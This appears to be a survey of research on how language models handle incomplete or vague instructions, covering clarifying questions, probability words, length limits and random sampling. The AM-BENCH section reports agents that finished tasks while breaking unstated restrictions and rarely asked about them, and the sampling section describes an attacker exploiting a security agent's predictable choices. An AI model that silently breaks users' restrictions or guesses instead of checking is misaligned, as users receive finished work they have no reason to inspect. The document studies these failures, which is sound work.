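| | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
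| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

On the software problems, GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts, gained 22 points and reached 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. But Sonnet 4.5 isn't always reluctant to ask. On MCP-Atlas it asked in 73% of attempts and gained 32 points. An agent can search a software project's many files for a missing detail, and 35 of the 100 shortened software problems were benign, compared with 20 of 100 on MCP-Atlas. That may explain some of the difference, though Sonnet 4.5 still did worse on the shortened software problems than on the complete ones.

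GPT-5.2's higher score with a detail missing does not reflect a real improvement. The 100 shortened software problems come from 75 originals, some used more than once, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. Small differences also mean little, since Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress on SWE-bench Pro was 7 points higher when the tool was available, even though the model never used it.

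Scoring agents on the best of three attempts also makes guessing look better than it is, because most users let an agent do a job once. An agent with a 50% chance of guessing a detail correctly, independently each time, will be right at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time.

### Missing goals, missing context and unstated restrictions

The effect of a gap depends heavily on what is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or producing a report from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. When the task is to count the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with no goal just identifies the file.

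Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tools. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody replied if an agent asked a question.

The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it respected the restrictions in the complete version. They counted a run as a success only if the agent did both. The last column estimates what the success rate would have been if the user had answered the agents' questions.

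| Gap in the instructions | Finished | Respected restrictions | Succeeded | Estimate with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
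| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Leaving out restrictions reduced overall success the most. The agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke one of the restrictions. This grading is harsh, since an agent can't obey a rule nobody gave it. But the risk to users is real, because they receive finished work and have no obvious reason to check how the agent produced it.

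Missing goals did the most harm to completion. Some of these agents sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, but they counted as failures because no reply came. To estimate what replies would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Agents seldom ask about a rule when nothing in the instructions suggests one exists. The estimate is optimistic because the researchers assumed that one question would recover all the missing information.

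Leaving a goal out completely was worse than stating it ambiguously when nobody replied, but better in the estimate with replies, probably because a missing goal is easier to notice. Pu and colleagues similarly found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could prompt them to ask.

Success with complete instructions did not reliably predict success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth across the six kinds of gap, averaging 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions in the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other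 three, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour without retraining a model.

### Early guesses in a conversation

People often supply details over several messages, and models tend to start answering before they have all of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds over later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours. The right answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

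The researchers did this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance was 39% lower in relative terms than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop. The models did worse in these conversations even though they could try an answer after every message and passed if any attempt was right.

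Models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces of the instruction as a list in a single message, so splitting it was not the problem in itself. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Over ten runs of each conversation, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points, while performance in the good runs fell by only 16%. Models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed full solutions too early and then relied on those solutions when new information arrived. Setting the temperature to zero left a gap of about 30 points.

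Repeating all the details in a final message recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got complete instructions at the start and 59.1% when it got them over a conversation. The final message raised the score to 76.6%. The model then had the same information as with complete instructions, but its own earlier answers were still in the conversation. A user in this situation will probably do better by starting a new conversation and putting everything in the first message.

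*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with some newer models, and all five still did worse in conversation. Scores dropped by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. The largest drop was 22.4 points, for the small open model Qwen3-14B. The two newest models had the smallest drops, which is mildly encouraging, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

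To measure how much a model's earlier replies hurt its final answer, the researchers took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. In tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The change helped a lot in tasks that involved calling software functions but hurt in coding tasks, perhaps because it also deleted useful drafts. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points across all tasks, so the model's own replies seem to account for a small part of the drop.

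Replacing a single reply could also correct the final answer. This worked for at least one reply in 48.4% of 157 selected failed conversations. Some of these successes were luck, since most conversations had several replies to try. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when guessing would lose more time on average than asking. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time a question takes. Guessing loses pL on average, so asking is better when pL > c, or p > c/L.

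Suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and asking a question takes 2. If the agent has a 40% chance of guessing wrong, guessing loses 12 minutes on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 5%, guessing loses 1.5 minutes on average, so it should guess, and preferably mention the assumption in its report. The two options are equal when the chance of a wrong guess is 2/30, or about 6.7%. If a wrong guess could destroy files that would take ten hours to replace, that threshold falls to 0.33%, so the agent should ask even if the chance of a mistake is only 1%.

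The calculation assumes that the user replies quickly and that the reply settles the matter. If the user is away until morning, an agent that waits could lose the whole night unless it has other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. Searching for a missing detail uses the agent's time but leaves the person free to help with another task. But each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better choice.

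The hardest number to obtain is p. Goloburda and colleagues found that models often gave much the same answer each time they were asked an incomplete question, so estimating p from the variation in repeated answers would give too low a value. An agent can reduce p by using what it already knows about the user, such as the kind of flight their earlier choices show they prefer.

Pu and colleagues state the same rule, but they measured the benefits and the number of questions separately and did not assign a value to the user's time. They did test whether an agent responds to a description of how available the user is. Sonnet 4.5 made 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks under each of several prompts. When the prompt described a very busy user, the model asked 124 questions, and access to the user raised its partial-progress score by 16.7 points. With the ordinary prompt, it asked 186 questions and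 gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions therefore added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

Training can make agents ask more, at the risk that they ask when they don't need to. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask and did so on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3. Across vague and complete instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. This is lower than its rate on the vague ones, so it presumably also asked about some complete instructions.

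### Asking the useful question

A clarifying question that settles the matter only half the time saves half as much time on average. If a guess has a 10% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, as before, a question that always settles the matter saves an average of 3 minutes and takes 2. One that works half the time saves only 1.5 minutes, which is less than it takes. So it matters whether models can tell which detail they need.

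In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this with problems that each lack exactly one fact. They describe a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and the rules connecting them. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left depends on how many she had at first. The model chooses a question from a list, or the option of asking nothing, and passes if the answer to its question would complete the problem.

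The researchers ran the test between June 2024 and March 2025, on models that are now old. In school mathematics, OpenAI's o1-preview chose a right question 91% of the time for problems in words and 98% for problems in equations. With a plain prompt, the best result on logic puzzles was 50%, also from o1-preview, and the best on planning problems about stacking blocks was 47%, from an early Gemini reasoning model. Guessing a right question is harder on those problems, which have about 40 options on average, compared with three or four in mathematics. But a simple search program that followed the rules up to ten steps chose a right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. On the planning problems, the models seldom said they weren't sure when given that option.

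Models that could solve a complete problem could not always identify the fact missing from an incomplete version. GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of every logic puzzle, yet chose a right question for only 27% of them. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because each answer is either true or false and a puzzle can have several complete versions, so a model could pass this check partly by luck. In the planning problems, where a lucky solution is much less likely, the Gemini model chose a right question for 47% of all problems and 54% of those it could solve when complete.

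Real users don't offer a list of questions to choose from, and they can't answer everything. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports of software problems, and the share of problems that a coding agent could fix fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as the exact message or the place where the program crashed, seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to make the fix. A description of what the program should have done mattered less. The margins of error overlap, so this order is uncertain, but it makes sense that an error message helps an agent find the faulty code.

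They also compared questions that could be answered from the complete report with questions that couldn't. Users can usually say which web address appears in an error message, but few could describe the internal state of a program's cache, even if that would help the agent. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results, and sometimes made them worse by filling the agent's context with irrelevant information.

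The researchers then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, whose only task was to ask questions before the coding agent starts. Training rewarded questions users could answer about the most useful kinds of information, and discouraged repetition. With this model's questions, the agent resolved 36.8% of the incomplete reports, about the same as with questions from GPT-5. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

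In this experiment, GPT-5 also played the user and answered from the complete report. A real user might not know what the report's author knew, or might be able to run the program again and find out more. Real users can also ignore the questions, and are more likely to when there are five.

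## Approximate words and limits: "likely", "most" and "about 200 words"

A clarifying question only helps if the user knows the answer. Someone who asks for a summary of "about 200 words" rarely has an exact range in mind, and might find it odd if the assistant asked whether 221 words would be too many. The same goes for "likely", "most" and "slightly", so the model has to choose a number or range itself.

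### Degrees of fit

In ordinary set theory, an item either belongs to a set or doesn't. If "about 200 words" has an upper limit of 220, a text of 221 words doesn't qualify at all. In 1965 the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets, in which an item belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reader decides that a text of 180 to 220 words fully fits "about 200 words", and that a text of 150 or 250 words doesn't fit at all. If the degree of fit changes steadily in between, a text of n words fits to degree (n − 150)/30 from 150 to 180 words and (250 − n)/30 from 220 to 250 words. A text of 235 words therefore fits to degree 15/30, or 0.5.

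That 0.5 measures how well 235 words fit the limit, not the probability that they fit. Anyone can count the words, and further information won't change the score. By contrast, a model that writes 200 words half the time and 400 words the other half has a 50% chance of meeting the limit. That uncertainty ends once the text is written, because 200 words fit the limit fully and 400 don't fit it at all.

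Degrees also follow different arithmetic from probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, but a text of 235 words can fit "about 200" to degree 0.5 and "about 250" to degree 1. Zadeh combined two conditions with "and" by taking the lower of their degrees. A text that fits "about 200 words" to degree 0.5 and "friendly" to degree 0.8 therefore fits both to degree 0.5, whereas two independent events with those probabilities have a 0.4 probability of both happening.

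The limits of 150, 180, 220 and 250 are one reader's choice, but researchers can also fit such curves to how people use words. *PAA* (2026) does this for "just" and "recently". People split between the two words when they describe a recent event, and their preference shifts gradually as more time passes. Unlike sharp cutoffs, overlapping curves can reproduce that split if the chance that a speaker picks a word is proportional to how well it fits. If "just" fitted an event to degree 0.6 and "recently" to degree 0.2, speakers would choose "just" 75% of the time.

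### Probability words

"Likely" is a vague description of a probability, so it involves both ideas. A 75% chance might fit the word fully and a 55% chance only partly.

Early language models barely distinguished probability words such as "likely". Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, gave GPT-2 and RoBERTa pairs of sentences that differed only in the probability word. The models picked the better-fitting word 46% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for two researchers.

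Current models do far better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, including "very unlikely", "improbable", "possible", "probable" and "almost certain". The models ranged from Llama 3 8B, a small open one, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper compared their answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

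The models' averages followed the same order as people's. They also agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", which is unsurprising because the prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 in almost those terms. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. People also disagree with one another about this word, using it for anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

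Models also gave slightly higher numbers than people for most of the other words. The published figures for pairs of opposites show roughly how much higher. If two opposites divided the scale evenly, their numbers would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | 98 | 99.9 | +1.0 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 93 | 95.7 | +1.4 |
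| Improbable / probable | 84 | 91.3 | +3.6 |
| Unlikely / likely | 85 | 95.7 | +5.4 |

A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will therefore tend to assume a slightly lower risk than the model assigns to that word. This difference of a few percentage points seldom matters in practice, and people's own readings of the word differ by more than that.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently from numbers to words and back. They gave the model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6.0 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four models did worse: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

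Some error is unavoidable because each phrase covers a range of numbers. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is 25/k. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its minimum error would be about 1.7 points. The researchers attribute the rest to inconsistency, but some of it could come from uneven spacing, since English probably has more phrases for "nearly certain" than for 35%.

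Asking for a short explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's. It also caused some strange mistakes. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes rated "certain" or "almost certain" as very improbable because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report much larger differences, but they used a different measure. They compiled the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then had models answer questions and express their uncertainty in words. They fitted a value to each expression based on how often the answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value was 0.355 for "very likely", compared with 0.853 for people, and 0.677 for "almost certain", compared with 0.92.

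These values concern the model's confidence in its own answers, so they can't be compared directly with the numbers Petridis and colleagues collected. They may not even be probabilities. "Likely" has a value of 0, and all the GPT-4o values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places, which looks like a ranking or some other rescaling. Their order still suggests that GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely", although people take "very likely" to express much more confidence.

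### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A model's interpretation of a probability word can change with the claim the word is attached to. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. When nobody could check the claim, seven of the models matched the most common human responses better than individual people did.

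The researchers then used trivia statements, some true and some false. Whether a statement was true should have made no difference, because the question was about the speaker's belief. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and the gap for "possible" was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap.

The same thing happened when ChatGPT wrote headlines in June 2024. In one passage, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and the headline said they "conclude" this. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raised the risk of autism, and the headline mentioned a "possible link". The weaker headline misreports what the scientists in the passage believed, though it may be better for readers because the claim is false.

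These models are now old, and Petridis and colleagues tested words without any claim attached, so their results don't show whether newer models have the same bias.

### "Slightly" and "drastically" as instructions

A model that acts on a vague word has to choose one number. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 does this. The model controlled how architects divided their working time among three activities, and got instructions to increase the time for innovation. Each instruction used one of ten words for the size of the increase, such as "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically".

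When the prompt didn't give the current share, the ten words produced only five typical results at temperature zero. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, a lower share than "slightly" did, perhaps because the model treated it as a call for restraint.

When the prompt did give the current share, that number usually mattered more than the word. When the current share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. The difference was 5 points at 50%, and at 75% all ten words produced 80%. Some narrowing makes sense, because a higher current share leaves less time to reassign.

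When the share started at 89%, the weaker words still produced small increases, but the model changed nothing for several of the stronger ones, typically explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%. That is defensible, since a considerable increase from 89% is hardly possible. But "drastically" usually moved the share up to the limit, so the model wasn't applying this reasoning consistently.

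Tabach tested one small model in an invented setting and ranked the words himself, without a comparison group of people. But the model set exact numbers correctly whenever he asked for them, so a user who cares about the size of a change would do better to give a figure.

### "Most", "few" and other quantifiers

Quantifiers such as "most" and "few" describe a proportion loosely. In *FRoG*, Li, Sun and Liu (2024) built a test from mathematics problems that contain a percentage. They hid the percentage, gave language models the final answer and asked which of several quantifiers came closest to the hidden number.

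In one problem, Kelly's salary falls by 8%, then by 14%, then by a hidden percentage, for a total cut of 35.12%. The hidden cut is 18%, because 0.92 × 0.86 × 0.82 is about 0.649. The model then has to choose the closest match to 18% from "few", "some", "tiny amount" and "small amount". The correct option is the one whose average human rating is nearest to 18%. The ratings come from the QuRe dataset, which *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) also used.

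Most models scored between 15% and 30%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. In 8 of 15 model families, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Most models scored significantly higher when the options were percentages, which suggests the arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty.

Low scores on this test are hard to interpret. In the harder version, the wrong options are the quantifiers closest in meaning to the right one, and a careful person could easily disagree with the average rating. A few models also failed partly because they replied in the wrong format, such as computer code.

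The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, are also long out of date. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) used the same test on somewhat newer open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a component trained for fuzzy reasoning changed their accuracy on the harder version by −0.1 to +1.9 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models that process both images and text use quantifiers in several languages. Reasoning models such as o4-mini outperformed general-purpose ones, but they still differed from people in the range of quantities for which they used each word. "Many" and "some" were the hardest.

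### Text length

A model asked for "about 200 words" could treat the limit as strictly as "exactly 200 words", vary the length around 200 to suit the content, or write as much as it would have without a limit. Comparing the lengths of its responses to the same tasks with each wording and with no limit would show which it does.

In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison. They gave 26 models 360 writing, summarizing, reasoning and question-answering tasks in English and Chinese, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). They tested each length as "equal to", "at most" and "at least", but did not test "about".

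For "equal to", the score falls gradually as the relative error d moves away from zero, where d is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. A text that is too short (negative d) scores 100 × exp(5d), and one that is too long scores 100 × exp(−2d). The score works much like a degree of membership, even though the instruction is exact. A developer could also use such a score as a weight while the model generates text.

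| Length when 200 words were requested | Degree of "about 200" in the earlier example | LIFEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 28.7 |
| 180 | 1 | 60.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 220 | 1 | 81.9 |
| 235 | 0.5 | 70.5 |
| 250 | 0 | 60.7 |

LIFEBench penalizes a text more for being too short than for being too long, because a user can cut extra words. If the target is 200 words, texts of 180 and 250 words get the same score. Someone filling a fixed space on a page might prefer a text that is too short to one that is too long.

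When asked for an exact length, GPT-4o missed it by 31% on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 28% and o3-mini, the best model, by 13%. An error of 31% on a 200-word text would mean 138 or 262 words, neither of which fits "about 200" in the example. But the averages include very long texts, and most models did reasonably well on short ones. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' inability to tell how many words they had written. So even if a model treats a limit as strict, its output can look as if it had treated the limit as approximate.

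Most models scored higher on "at most" limits than on "at least" limits. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on "at most" and 72.6 on "at least". A model that ignored the limits and wrote short texts would produce the same pattern, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o responds more to upper limits.

Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers use round numbers loosely, while a number such as 52 implies precision. A request for "200 words" may therefore allow some room even without "about". LIFEBench uses lengths such as 128 and 256, which don't look round to most people, so it isn't a good guide to how models treat "200 words".

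Some instructions set no number. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models followed the instruction to vary sentence length in 87% to 99.7% of cases, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The instruction doesn't specify how much variation is enough, so these rates depend on how much the judge counted as enough.

### Budgets and preferences

Approximate limits get harder to follow when the user would trade one for another. Suppose someone wants a hotel for "about $150" that is "close to the station". Hotel A costs $150 and is a 21-minute walk from the station, while Hotel B costs $170 and is 9 minutes away.

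Suppose a price fits fully up to $160 and not at all at $200, and a walk fits fully up to 5 minutes and not at all at 25. Hotel A's price fits to degree 1 and its walk to degree 0.2. Hotel B's price fits to degree 0.75 and its walk to degree 0.8. Under Zadeh's rule for "and", hotel B is clearly better, at 0.75 compared with 0.2. But a model that treats $160 as a strict limit would discard hotel B, and one that ignores the price might pick a $400 hotel next to the station.

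None of the experiments above tests a choice like this. Tabach's shares of working time resemble a budget, but the instruction covered only one of those shares. Agents in AM-BENCH broke loosely worded restrictions far more often than precise ones, though the harsh grading may explain some of the difference.

The user can say how much each minute less of walking is worth to them. If it is worth $2, hotel B's shorter walk is worth $24, which is more than the extra $20 the hotel costs.

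## Random draws: coin flips, dice and stated distributions

A model can fail to follow an instruction even when it gives an exact number, if that number is a probability. Suppose a company wants to simulate a survey in which 30% of people answer yes. It sends a model the same request 1,000 times, each time asking for one answer that should be yes with probability 0.3. The requests are separate, so the model can't see its other answers. About 300 of the answers should be yes. This is a distributional constraint, so we can tell whether the model followed it only by checking the proportion of each answer.

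Developers also need random draws when a model has to vary its moves in a game, shuffle the answers in a quiz, or choose a server to inspect without becoming predictable.

### Testing a coin

A fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 flips, so a test has to define how far from 50 is too far. The chi-square statistic takes the difference between the observed and expected count for each outcome, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. For 70 heads and 30 tails, that gives:

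(70 − 50)² / 50 + (30 − 50)² / 50 = 8 + 8 = 16

A fair coin gives a value above 6.63 in about 1% of sets of 100 flips, and reaches 16 less than once in 10,000.

Larger tests detect smaller biases. Getting 55 heads in 100 flips gives a chi-square statistic of 1, which is consistent with a fair coin, but 550 in 1,000 gives 10, which is strong evidence of bias. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the bias is large. One measure of its size is the total variation distance, the share of draws that would have to change to match the target. For 70 heads in 100 it is 0.2, because 20 heads would have to become tails.

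Draws can have the right proportions without being random. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is 50% heads, but anyone could predict the next flip.

### One long list or a thousand requests

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 distributions. These included a coin weighted to give ones 70% of the time, the bell-shaped normal distribution, and less familiar ones such as the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 draws in a single response and another 1,000 through separate requests, all at temperature 1. They checked whether the draws fit the distribution with the chi-square test for outcomes that can be counted and a similar test for continuous numbers. A true random source would fail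 these tests about 1% of the time.

When the models wrote all the numbers in one response, the best passed 6 of the 15 tests and the median model passed 1. When the numbers came from separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the 70/30 coin test.

These biases were large enough to show up in a small sample. On the 70/30 coin, seven of the models had an error of about 0.3, which is what a model would get by choosing the more likely side every time.

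When a model writes a long list, its earlier numbers stay in its context, so it can correct for an excess of ones, which probably explains the better results. But in a follow-up with two models, errors grew once the lists exceeded about 1,000 numbers. The numbers in a list also depend on one another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports lists whose values repeated every ten draws, so the proportions could look right even though the sequence was predictable.

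The same failures appear in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six of the models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, in separate requests, and to choose the position of the right answer uniformly at random. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%, so a student could get more than half the questions right by always choosing C. In another task, the models wrote descriptions of people for an image generator and were told to make 20% of the people Hispanic. GPT-4o's 1,000 descriptions included no Hispanic people.

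### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Models often sample a distribution wrongly even when they understand it. Gu and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families with 1,024 separate requests for each distribution. The reasoning traces showed a good understanding of the targets, but even when drawing digits from 0 to 9, the models chose certain numbers, such as 7, far too often.

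Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured separately how well models draw from a distribution and how well they describe it. When they told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one response, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance was 0.52 for drawing and 0.03 for describing.

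When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, the model's answer switched from A to B. The model was therefore responding to the instruction, but it picked the more likely option every time. If all options are equally likely, its answer depends on other biases. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

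Some of these preferences depend on details that should be irrelevant. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, changing the order of "left, right, up, down, fire" in the prompt changed which word a model favoured. The prompt's language can matter too. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly when asked in English for an integer from −10 to 10, but showed no variety when asked in Chinese. A model that passes a test with one prompt may fail with another. The preferences are also distinctive, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) discusses using them to identify which model is answering.

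An opponent can exploit such preferences. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, choosing each with equal probability. If the agent does this, an attacker who targets one server succeeds 75% of the time, which is the lowest rate the agent can guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of requests and server D in 0.1%, so an attacker who always targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

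Training after the first stage seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 2, an open model with a released copy from each training stage. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Gu and colleagues examined the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 in the newer OLMo 3. They ranged from 5.7% to 13.6% in the base model, but in the reasoning version the digit 3 had a probability of 69.4%.

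This fits how developers train models, since the usual rewards don't require fixed proportions. But base models aren't reliable samplers either. Jang and colleagues compared three with their instruction-tuned versions, and all three base models failed on both uneven five-way distributions.

### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

The temperature needed to produce a stated distribution depends on the gap between the options' scores, so raising the temperature is not a simple remedy. Under softmax, the ratio between two options' probabilities is exp(gap / T), so a 70/30 split requires T to equal the gap divided by about 0.85.

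Jang and colleagues found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between GPT-4o's top two tokens. The table shows the effect of a gap of 14.

| Temperature | Leading option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 2 (the maximum OpenAI allows) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 16.5 | 70.0% | 30.0% |

Removing the maximum temperature wouldn't help, because temperature applies to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 50,000 other tokens have scores 30 below the leader. At temperature 1 they almost never appear. At temperature 16.5, each is about 0.16 times as likely as the leader, and together they are more than 5,000 times as likely as the two valid options combined, so the model would write nonsense. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10. The draws still failed the tests, and the models often didn't answer in the required format.

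A single temperature wouldn't suit every prompt. With a logit gap of 3.75 between two options, a 70/30 split needs a temperature of about 4.4. Changing the temperature also can't change which option is more likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. A higher temperature would move this towards 0.5 and a lower one towards 1, so no temperature could bring it close to 0.005. The best method they tried without further training removed only 19% of the error, so they trained the model towards the target proportions.

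### Verbalized rejection sampling

Statisticians use rejection sampling to turn draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had language models carry out the main step in words. Suppose the target is 30% ones and 70% zeros:

1. A program flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1.
2. It sends the model a description of the target, a description of the fair coin, and the proposed number.
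3. The model writes out its reasoning and replies T to accept the number or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps an accepted number. After a rejection, it flips the coin again and sends a new request.

The correct acceptance rates come from comparing the two distributions. The target has 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as many zeros as the fair coin and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 times as many ones. Dividing both ratios by the larger one gives 1 for zeros and 0.43 for ones, so the model should accept every 0 and 43% of the 1s.

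| | Zeros | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in 1,000 flips | 500 | 500 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 42.9% |
| Accepted | 500 | 214 |
| Share of accepted numbers | 70% | 30% |

The program makes an average of 1.4 requests for each number it keeps. When a fair coin generates the proposals, the average is at most two for any target distribution with two outcomes.

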